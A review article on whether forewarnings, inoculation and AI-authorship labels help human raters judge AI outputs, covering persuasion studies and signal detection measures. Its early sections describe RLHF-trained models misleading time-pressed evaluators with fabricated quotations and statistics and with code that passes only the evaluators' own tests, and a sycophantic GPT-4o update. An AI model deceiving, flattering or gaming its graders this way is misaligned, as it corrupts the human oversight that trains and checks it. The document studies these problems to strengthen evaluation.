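# Warnings, inoculation and AI-authorship labels as protection for people who judge AI outputs

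## What are these defenses, and why might human evaluators need them?

AI developers pay people to judge what their systems write. These human evaluators, also known as raters or graders, score an answer, compare it with another, or mark it right or wrong. Developers use these verdicts to measure and train their systems, but a persuasive but wrong answer can earn a favorable verdict. Researchers have tried three ways of protecting people against persuasion: warning them that it may come, training them beforehand to recognize it, and telling them that an AI wrote the text. Most of the trials measured the opinions of members of the public, so applying their results to graders requires further argument.

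In an experiment reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an AI persuaded a human evaluator to accept a wrong answer. The evaluator had three minutes, a long article, and a question about redirecting funds in connection with open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. Redirecting the money could either improve the publications overall or bring publishers more funds. The first answer was correct, but nothing on the screen argued for it. The AI chose the second and supported it with fabricated evidence that looked like quotations from the article, including researchers' names, dates and sums ($1.7 billion a year for the British economy and $16 billion for the American). The evaluator agreed, commenting that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

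### How a rating becomes training

Such a verdict affects more than the output being judged because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for shaping chatbots. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) describes three steps. First, people rate a set of outputs with a yes or no, a ranking, or comments in their own words. The developer then trains a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because there is too little human labor to rate everything the training needs. Finally, the developer adjusts the AI until its outputs score well with the reward model.

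*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) explains that when raters compare two answers, the usual reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Each answer gets a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Whether an answer is true affects its score only through the raters' choices. If raters pick a fluent wrong answer over a plain right one 73 times in 100, the best fit scores the wrong answer one full unit higher, and the last step of RLHF moves the AI toward answers of that sort.

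Wen and colleagues distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how the reward model, a cheap stand-in for that person, scores it. An AI can raise both approval and the score by being right or by seeming right. On questions it can't answer, it can raise them only by seeming right.

### An early demonstration and the dispute over it

To see whether this happens, Wen and colleagues had people judge the outputs of two small language models, of about 7 billion parameters, before and after RLHF. One task used questions from QuALITY about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The 35 evaluators were hired through the freelance site Upwork, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. They saw the AI's choice and its argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. They earned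 $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. The other task used programming problems from APPS. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions; reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
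| Reading questions; reward model trained on the public's chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming; reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, which makes the before and after results comparable. Human approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three setups, while correctness barely changed. In the first setup, the evaluators ended up performing worse than chance.

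Carelessness doesn't explain why evaluators were misled more often after RLHF. They used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and on programs they spent slightly longer after it (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more relevant. Its faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few tests a person would think of writing. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness instead, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

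They note that the experiment was limited to two kinds of task, did not vary the evaluators' ability, and asked only for a right-or-wrong verdict, though more detailed feedback might be more reliable.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise a more damaging objection, about the training, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and argued that major bugs may account for much of the result. The software cut the stories off so early that, by an estimate from GPT-4o, 86 to 88% of the reading questions were unanswerable for the AI in training. The reward model was never given the story at all, so it couldn't judge whether an answer was correct, and the AI couldn't learn to answer correctly. Of the three setups, they reran only the one with the general reward model, using the full stories, a newer AI and a prompt to reason step by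 step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the AI no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer AI and the prompt, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern still did not return, so the missing text was not the whole cause. They did not test the newer AI and the prompt separately or repeat the human study.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that truncation is common in popular training software, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates a person with no time to check a long text. The second point has some force, because some graders are hurried. The first is weaker, because a developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to hide the story from the system answering.

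The dispute doesn't change the finding that people under time pressure accepted more wrong answers after training had rewarded the AI for sounding convincing. But the 2024 experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary, competently run RLHF produces this effect, or one this large.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF brought the share of responses with a perfect rating above 80%, and that on a benchmark of marketplace conversations it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The model became noticeably sycophantic, flattering people and validating their doubts and anger, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding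 on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new signal was probably one of several causes, and the users who tried the model before release had seemed to like it. These users were customers reacting to their own conversations rather than graders following instructions, but in theory a bias in paid graders' preferences would act the same way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) both treat such a bias as something the reward model learns and further training can amplify.

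Researchers have also tested the graders themselves in newer studies. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers, half of which were wrong, to hard entrance-exam problems in science and mathematics. Adding an explanation that argued for the answer made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Acceptance rose from 61% to 75% for right answers and, by the published rates, from about 53% to 58% for wrong ones. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 53.8% to 58.3%. With 25 people per group, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. In Wu's study, 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and then had to justify the choice. On some trials, Wu secretly showed them the response they had rejected. They missed 91% of the swaps and often defended an answer they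 had just turned down.

### Four kinds of defense

None of the defenses changes the AI. Each gives the evaluator a piece of information, and the pieces differ.

An AI-authorship label is a notice that an AI wrote a text or that the user is talking to an AI. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, placed the label "This chatbot is AI, not human" above a chat window. The label identifies the source but gives no information about its aims or reliability. People hired to grade AI answers already know the source, so the label is unlikely to protect them, whatever effect it has on the public.

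A forewarning tells people, before they see a message, that it may be meant to persuade or mislead them. Another group in the same experiment read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." This warning gives readers a reason for suspicion that a bare label doesn't, but it doesn't tell them which of the chatbot's statements to suspect.

An intent disclosure is a forewarning that states what a particular AI has been told to achieve. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) showed people a card reading "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion," followed by the exact position it would argue for and the text of its instructions. The card added that the chatbot had been told not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. Such a disclosure requires someone to know the AI's aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr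 knew it because they had given their chatbot its instructions. Nobody instructed the models in the 2024 experiment to mislead; they had learned what scored well. The nearest honest disclosure for a grader would be something like "training has rewarded this system for winning approval," which doesn't identify any particular answer as wrong.

Inoculation is training that warns people of an attack on their judgment and shows them a weakened example together with its refutation, on the analogy of a vaccine. When the target is misinformation the usual word is prebunking, and it typically takes the form of a short text, video or game. For graders, an item based on the open-access question might run: "Some answers invent figures to win you over. Example: 'Open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the economy, so publishers will have more funds.' Search the article for the figure. Then notice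 that money for the economy is not money for publishers." An item like this teaches what a trick looks like and how to check for it, and it works without knowledge of what a given AI is after. It covers only the tricks its designers thought of. ("Inoculation prompting," which figures in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), is something else: a method for training models, in which the prompt goes to the AI and not to a person.)

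### Measuring persuasion is not the same as measuring grading

In most experiments on these defenses, people give their opinion on the same issue twice. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans rate their support for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, from 0 to 100, then read an AI-written message in its favor and rate their support again. The difference between the ratings is the attitude change, and a label is considered effective if people who see it change less than people who don't. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took ratings before and after a live chat, averaging three each time and following the procedure of Hackenburg and colleagues (2025). A policy question has no correct answer, so a person whose support rises by ten points has made no error. If a warning cuts the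 rise to five, the ratings can't show whether that person saw through a trick or ignored a good argument. A grader's verdict on a factual answer is right or wrong, so researchers can separate discrimination (telling correct from incorrect) from criterion (how much support a person demands before accepting anything). Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, came closer to grading by paying people for correct answers to two-choice quiz questions while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, argued for one of the options. People working alone got 70.2% right, compared with 82.4% when the AI argued for the correct option and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. A warning that made everyone ignore the AI would bring both figures back to about 70%, a gain of fifteen points on questions where the AI argued for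 the wrong option and a loss of twelve on questions where it argued for the correct one. In a study of attitude change, both effects would count as successful resistance.

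## How can we tell whether a defense improved judgment?

Rejecting a correct argument is as much an error as accepting a wrong one, so a study that measures only how often people resist arguments can't show whether their judgment improved.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave about half of 274 people a fifteen-minute tutorial in which they played a language model in training, while the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to extract money for no particular cause, and one steered people toward a featured hotel. The tutorial cut the odds that a chatbot succeeded by 42%, and success rates fell for all three chatbots, including the one raising money for charity. Fan and colleagues concede that the resistance "does not distinguish between manipulative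 and legitimate persuasive intent."

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a short warning roughly halved attitude change on political questions. Every chatbot in their experiments was instructed to persuade, so they couldn't observe how warned people treat an AI that is simply informing them. General trust in AI did not fall significantly, which they interpret as evidence that the warning's effect was targeted. But they leave open whether people became more discerning or just more skeptical. Increased skepticism is a real possibility, since Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) found it in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, which tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in three countries.

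### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory separates the two effects. Psychologists first used it to study how well people pick out a signal from noise. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues (2022), in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, applied it to news, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, to people who check the outputs of AI systems. An evaluator who accepts or rejects answers can produce four results:

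| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Hit | Miss |
| Wrong answer | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. H and F determine the rest of the table, since the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

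In the theory, each answer leaves the evaluator with an impression of how well supported it is. Impressions of correct answers form a bell curve, and impressions of wrong answers form another one, lower on the scale but overlapping with the first. The evaluator sets a bar somewhere on the scale and accepts whatever clears it. H and F therefore depend on how far apart the curves are and on where the bar stands. The distance between the curves is discrimination, d′, and the position of the bar is the criterion, c:

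d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.3) = −0.52. A d′ of zero means the evaluator accepts right and wrong answers equally often. With 99% hits and 1% false alarms, d′ is 4.65. A c of zero means the evaluator's bar is halfway between the two curves, a negative c means the evaluator is lenient, and a positive c means the evaluator is suspicious.

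Batailler and colleagues point out that these formulas assume the two curves are equally wide, and that a variant of the theory handles unequal ones. Perfect scores would make d′ infinite, so they also suggest replacing a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items. Someone who accepts all 20 correct answers then gets a hit rate of 0.975.

### Two warnings that look equally good

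Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. Two different warnings each cut acceptance of wrong answers to 30%. The first only makes the evaluator more suspicious, so d′, which measures how well they tell correct answers from wrong ones, stays at 1.28. Since z(0.30) is −0.52, z(H) must be 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76, so H, the acceptance rate for correct answers, falls to about 78%. The second warning helps the evaluator recognize wrong answers, and acceptance of correct ones stays at 90%.

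| | Accepts correct | Accepts wrong | d′ | c | Accuracy, half of answers correct | Accuracy, 90% of answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 | 70% | 86% |
| Warning that only adds suspicion | 78% | 30% | 1.28 | −0.12 | 74% | 77% |
| Warning that improves discrimination | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 80% | 88% |

The two warnings would score the same in an experiment that used only wrong answers. Their scores differ only if the test includes correct answers, and the size of the difference depends on the base rate p, the share of all answers that are correct. Accuracy is p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F).

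When half the answers are correct, suspicion alone improves accuracy because this evaluator started out too lenient. An accuracy of 74% is about the most that anyone with a d′ of 1.28 can reach at that base rate. When 90% are correct, the same suspicion lowers accuracy. Out of 1,000 answers, the warned evaluator catches 20 more of the 100 wrong ones but rejects 112 more of the 900 correct ones. In this example, the added suspicion lowers accuracy when more than about 62% of the answers are correct.

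This matters for anyone grading a model that is usually right. A warning that looks protective in a laboratory test where half or more of the answers are wrong could make such a grader worse. (When graders choose the better of two answers, suspicion that falls equally on both cannot change the choice.)

A developer might still want the suspicion if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a correct one, which in the example means more than about five and a half times as bad. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, allow for unequal weights but ask researchers to state them before the experiment. Raw accuracy can also mislead when most answers are correct. An evaluator who accepted every answer without reading it would score 90%, higher than all three rows of the table.

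The value in the c column also rises under the second warning, even though the evaluator's bar hasn't moved. This happens because c measures the bar from the midpoint between the curves, and that midpoint fell when the curve for wrong answers shifted down. A higher c is therefore a sign of pure suspicion only when d′ hasn't changed.

Whether people need more suspicion depends on how suspicious they already are. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants, found that people are slightly better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, so news readers already lean toward doubt. Graders of AI answers may lean the other way. In the exam-problem study by Palod and colleagues, d′ calculated from the acceptance rates rises from about 0.20 without explanations to 0.47 with them, while c falls from about −0.18 to −0.44. On these rough figures,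 the explanations made people somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but also more lenient. A warning that simply cancelled the explanations' influence would have undone both changes.

Gawronski, Nahon and Ng (2024), in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, argue for finding out which fault people have before designing a remedy. Besides poor discrimination and a low bar, they consider a third possible fault, myside bias, which means setting a lower bar for claims that fit one's own views. They say a defense can be worthwhile without raising d′, for instance by reducing myside bias, but should never lower d′. They also cite a study in which American partisans set a much higher bar for sharing a claim than for calling it true, yet their sharing decisions separated true claims from false ones no better than chance.

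### Measures that mistake suspicion for skill

Guay and colleagues recommend that researchers show people a mix of true and false items and compute discernment, the average rating of the true items minus the average rating of the false ones, then check each average separately to see which one moved. This corrects the worst fault of tests that use only false items, which is that anyone who disbelieves everything scores well.

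But it doesn't fully remove the problem. In the worked example, the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers is 40 percentage points without a warning and about 48 with the warning that only makes people more suspicious. Discernment appears to have improved, even though d′ is unchanged.

Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, show that rating scales make this problem worse, because the gap between average ratings of true and fake news can change even when people's ability to tell them apart does not. They modelled people rating news from 1 to 7 and kept the curves for true and fake items one standard deviation apart. The gap was 1.00 when people spread their ratings over the scale, 1.18 when they became stricter, and 2.18 when they used mostly 1s and 7s.

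Higham and colleagues recommend the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve instead. To draw the curve, a researcher uses each point on the rating scale as the cutoff for acceptance and plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen correct item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In the worked example, the theoretical area is 0.82 both without a warning and with the suspicious warning, and 0.90 with the warning that improves discrimination. Across the three models of the rating scale, the area varied by only 0.019.

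Whether a defense appears to improve judgment can depend on the measure. In an experiment on *Bad News*, a game meant to inoculate players against fake news, ratings of both true and fake posts fell after play, but ratings of fake posts fell further. By the difference score, the game had improved discernment. Higham and colleagues reanalyzed the data from 1,216 players and found no significant change in the area under the curve (0.82 before play and 0.83 after), while the players' criterion had become clearly stricter. This is one experiment, and Stafford reports in *Helping people spot misinformation* that a later meta-analysis of 33 studies found that inoculation improved discernment without making the criterion stricter.

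*Beyond Belief* (2026) reports both quantities, though its subjects were language models, not people. On LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, several interventions raised c by 0.28 to 0.33 and changed the area by less than 0.005, so they made the model more suspicious but barely changed how well it told true claims from false ones. On Gemma-2-27B-IT, a bare forewarning raised the area by 0.061. Measuring only how often the models believed false claims would not have distinguished these effects.

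### What a sound test needs

A test of whether a defense helps human evaluators should have at least the following features.

- It includes both correct and wrong answers, enough of each to estimate H and F, in a mix close to that of the real job. The mix changes people's behavior as well as the arithmetic. In one study in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), labelers overlooked more than half of their targets when only 10% of items were targets, and pooling more people's judgments did not help. For someone checking a reliable model, the targets are the wrong answers. A test in which half the answers are wrong may therefore overstate how many errors the same person would catch at work.

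- The AI argues for correct answers as well as wrong ones, as it did in Liu and colleagues' quiz, so that simply ignoring it doesn't count as success. Where evaluators hold views on the subject, some answers should agree with those views and some should not, so that researchers can compare c for the two kinds and detect myside bias.

- A randomly chosen group judges the same answers with no warning. People who judge a second batch of items may have grown stricter, more practiced or more tired for reasons unrelated to the defense, and a before-and-after comparison mixes all of this together. A further group working without the AI would show whether the warned evaluators still gain anything from it.

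- Evaluators get no more feedback than their job would give them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, an adviser with a record of accurate advice persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a record of false advice 21%. Without feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, and the two advisers were statistically no different. A defense tested with an answer key at hand may owe its success to the key, which graders often lack.

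- Researchers record what people do as well as what they notice. In the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2% of people chose a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted it, against 22.4% with ordinary search placement, and most of this influence escaped their awareness. The two measures can also diverge when a defense works. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, found that alerts during a conversation cut the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%, yet people flagged no more of the manipulative messages and reported no greater awareness of them. A questionnaire would have missed the benefit. But a count of manipulative recommendations alone can't show whether the alerts also put people off good advice. For graders, the behavior to record is the verdict, on correct and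 wrong answers alike.

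## Does labeling a text as AI-written make it less persuasive?

Telling readers that an AI wrote a text seems to do little to stop the text from changing their opinions. But it often changes how they rate the text, so it may affect graders, whose job is to rate texts.

Gallegos and colleagues ran the most direct test of opinion, with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. They chose four questions on which few people hold firm views, so that the messages would have a good chance of persuading: geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), drug imports, salaries for college athletes, and the legal liability of social media platforms. They had GPT-4o write one message on each, using evidence and expert endorsement, and corrected its factual errors by hand. Everyone assigned to a question read the same message. One group read that it came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy," another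 that it came from a human policy expert with the same training, and a third saw no author.

On average the messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on the 0–100 scale. The labels made no significant difference:

| Comparison | Everyone: difference in points (95% confidence interval) | Without people who disbelieved their label |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 (−1.73 to 1.96) | −0.09 (−1.96 to 1.78) |
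| AI label against human label | −1.04 (−2.89 to 0.80) | −1.82 (−3.74 to 0.10) |

A minus sign means that the message was less persuasive with the AI label. The first row matters more for policy, because most labeling proposals would leave human writing unlabeled. Its interval is consistent with the label removing up to 1.7 points of the shift, or a little under a fifth. The experiment rules out a large protective effect but not a small one, and Gallegos and colleagues point out that even small effects can matter across a large population.

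Across the two labeled groups, 92.0% of people believed the label (94.6% of those told that an AI wrote the message and 89.3% of those told that a human did). Among people who saw no label, 31% thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. The AI label thus tripled the share of readers who attributed the message to an AI, but the message persuaded them just as well. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people found the message, how confident they were in their opinions, or whether they would share it.

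Older people were an exception. For them, the message was 3.13 points less persuasive with the AI label than with the human-expert label (interval 0.46 to 5.80). This doesn't show that an AI label protects older readers better than no label. Party, education, knowledge of the topic and experience with AI made no difference to the label's effect.

Gallegos and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Their label described the AI as an expert, which may have given it authority that a plain label would not. The messages were factual and logical, a style that tends to persuade regardless of who wrote it, and a label might weaken personal or emotional appeals more. The participants came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, where users are relatively familiar with AI text. The results also reflect Americans' views of AI in 2024.

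### Conversations with a supposed human

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in persuasion between a chatbot described as an AI and one described as an "expert," which participants could take to mean a human. The study tested conversations, where the speaker's identity might matter more than on a page because a chatbot can answer objections. The 955 participants each described either a conspiracy theory they believed or another claim that experts reject, and GPT-4o argued against the belief for two rounds, using facts and evidence. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for the conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other claims. Prompting the AI to sound more human also made no difference.

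The disguise did not convince everyone in the "expert" group. When they later described their partner, 45% clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. The "expert" group also had a higher dropout rate (47.5% against 42.7%), but the result held when Boissin and colleagues assumed that the dropouts had not changed their minds at all.

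In a newer experiment of the same kind, by contrast, people were persuaded less when they knew they were debating an AI. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited 554 British and American participants with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue with them about a conspiracy theory about the disease. A control group chatted about the fire department. People who knew they were debating an AI lost about 7 points of confidence in the theory. Those who thought they were debating a communication student, a trainee journalist or a trainee social worker lost 5.88 points more, making their total drop nearly twice as large. They also found their partner more neutral, which statistically accounted for much of the gap.

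Ballot and colleagues suggest that people weigh the source more carefully when their own health is at stake, and that attitudes to chatbots have become more negative since the earlier experiment. Another possible explanation is that the most trusting participants were overrepresented in the human group, because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human and applied no such test to the AI group. The removed and retained participants had similar ages, education and initial beliefs, but the researchers did not measure gullibility.

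Neither experiment included people who were told nothing about their partner. The 5.88-point difference could therefore arise because believing a partner is human makes them more persuasive, rather than because believing it is an AI makes it less so. If so, an AI label would reduce persuasion only among people who would otherwise assume they were talking to a human. Few chatbot users assume this, which may be why the label that Ibrahim and colleagues tested above a live chat had no effect.

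### Why a label can lower a rating but not an opinion

Labels appear to have a much larger effect when researchers ask people how persuasive a text is. In *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels* (Teigen, Madsen and colleagues, 2024), 199 British participants read dialogues in which one fictional character shows another an argument, such as one in favor of an invented stomach drug called Celunova. The participants then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the second character was to be persuaded. GPT-4 wrote all the arguments, but the dialogues attributed them to different sources.

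| Stated source | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55.8 | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| AI trained on data from the field | 57.3 | 55.0 | 61.7 |
| Average UK citizen | 71.2 | 62.7 | 66.5 |
| Doctor or analyst | 76.8 | 69.3 | 73.2 |

The human professional beat both AIs in all three fields. The average citizen beat both AIs in health, only the plain AI in finance, and neither by a significant margin in politics. Describing the AI as specially trained made no significant difference. This weakens the worry that the word "expert" hid a label effect in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. But participants were guessing how a fictional person would react, so the results may only reflect a belief that other people distrust AI.

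*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), reports a milder version of the same pattern in politics. Palmer and Spirling (2023) found that readers liked political arguments slightly less when they learned that an AI had written them. The survey also covers work by Böhm and colleagues, whose participants rated an adviser as less competent once they knew it was an AI, but thought no worse of the advice and were just as willing to use it.

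In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income. For half of them, it ended with an icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly lowered interest in the policy. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy (a difference of 0.022 points) or on general worry about misinformation. The penalty was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so some of it may have come from unfamiliarity with the technology. Wang and colleagues measured support only once, after the reading, so the article may not have persuaded anyone, in which case the label had no persuasion to reduce.

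The two kinds of result are compatible because readers use different information to rate an article than to form an opinion on an issue. They can use the label to judge how accurate an article is, since an unreliable author makes errors more likely. But when they decide whether colleges should pay athletes, they draw on the reasons in the message, and a good reason is equally good whoever wrote it. Readers may also remember the reason and forget the label. In a small study with 101 participants, Geiger and Erdfelder found that people recalled poorly which content came from an AI and which from a human.

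If a label lowered a message's perceived accuracy by 5% and its effect on opinion fell in proportion, a 10-point shift in opinion would become 9.5 points. An experiment with a margin of error of almost two points would not detect that difference. So a label may well reduce a message's effect on opinion, but by too little to protect readers.

Findings on images fit this account. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera took it, so the label removes that evidence. A written argument loses little of its force when readers learn that an AI wrote it.

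In some studies, labeling text as AI-written did reduce its influence. Noels and colleagues describe a study by Schneiders and colleagues in which people were more willing to act on an AI's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, but not when the advice was labeled. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect. Labels may have more influence in law and medicine because people often can't check the reasoning and have to take the author's word.

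A meta-analysis by Huang and Wang (2023) pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. As summarized in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, AI and human communicators were equally effective at changing perceptions, attitudes and behavior, but AI was less effective at changing what people said they intended to do. The meta-analysis compared AI with human communicators, not identical texts with different labels, and much has changed since 2023. Still, it gives no reason to expect labels to have a large effect on attitudes.

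### Swapping the labels

Graders often choose the better of two texts, and labels can have a large effect on which one they choose. Researchers show this by putting each label on the wrong text. If graders judged only the writing, their choices would stay the same.

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, collected 16,200 judgments from online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker compared a human text with one by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that tells one story in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 rewrite the story in 30 of those styles, and 556 people chose whether Queneau's version or the AI's better matched a given style. The table shows how often people chose the AI's text.

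| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing for readability (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 points |
| Summarizing news (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 points |
| Arguing a position (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 points |
| Matching a literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |

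Without labels, people slightly preferred the AI's writing in every task. Correct labels reversed this preference in the three older tasks and removed it in the literary one, while swapped labels made it much stronger than it was without labels. The texts stayed the same, so the labels must have caused these changes. The third row is the most relevant to persuasion because workers judged which paragraph supported its argument better, but nobody measured whether the paragraphs changed the workers' minds.

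The last column overstates the effect of an AI label alone, because swapping changes the labels on both texts at once. In the literary task, the AI did 7.5 points worse with correct labels than with no labels, and 6.2 points better with swapped labels. The human label also named Queneau, so some people may have deferred to a famous author. The smaller bias in the newer study might reflect growing acceptance of AI, but the studies also differed in their tasks, participants and label wording.

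Zhu and colleagues worry that a preference for human authorship could enter RLHF through graders' ratings. Labels would not affect the ratings when a grader compares two AI answers, since both would have the same label, but a preference for answers that merely sound human still could. Replacing the graders with AI models would not necessarily help. The 13 models that Haverals and Martin tested showed a bias of 34.3 points on the same literary task, two and a half times the bias humans showed.

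### Do labels help people tell good texts from bad?

A preference for one author over another is harmless if the texts are equally good. It is more important for graders that a label helps them tell sound texts from faulty ones, but two experiments that included both kinds suggest that it doesn't.

In the first, 433 Chinese participants rated eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention in the spring of 2024. GPT-4 wrote all of them, half to be accurate and half to spread a known rumor. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI." The notice lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised that of the false ones. An evaluator influenced this way would judge AI outputs less accurately with the label than without it.

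The pattern is odd, since ordinary distrust of AI should have lowered both ratings. One proposed explanation is that people see AI as objective, which helps a false claim presented as fact, but also as cold and unaccountable, which hurts a careful explanation. Alternatively, the notice may have made people less sure of their judgments. The accurate posts had been chosen to score above the middle of the scale and the false ones below it. If the notice pulled every rating toward the middle, accurate posts would score lower and false ones higher, even if people could still rank the posts equally well. The area under the ROC curve, which measures that ranking, would help separate the two explanations.

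The second experiment used faulty reasoning in place of false facts. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, had 505 Americans rate the logical accuracy of 32 comments on news stories from 1 to 5, after a brief introduction to logical fallacies. Half the comments contained one, such as a hasty generalization or an appeal to tradition. Each participant saw the same description of the author throughout. These are the average ratings of the comments with fallacies:

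| Stated author | Average rating of faulty comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

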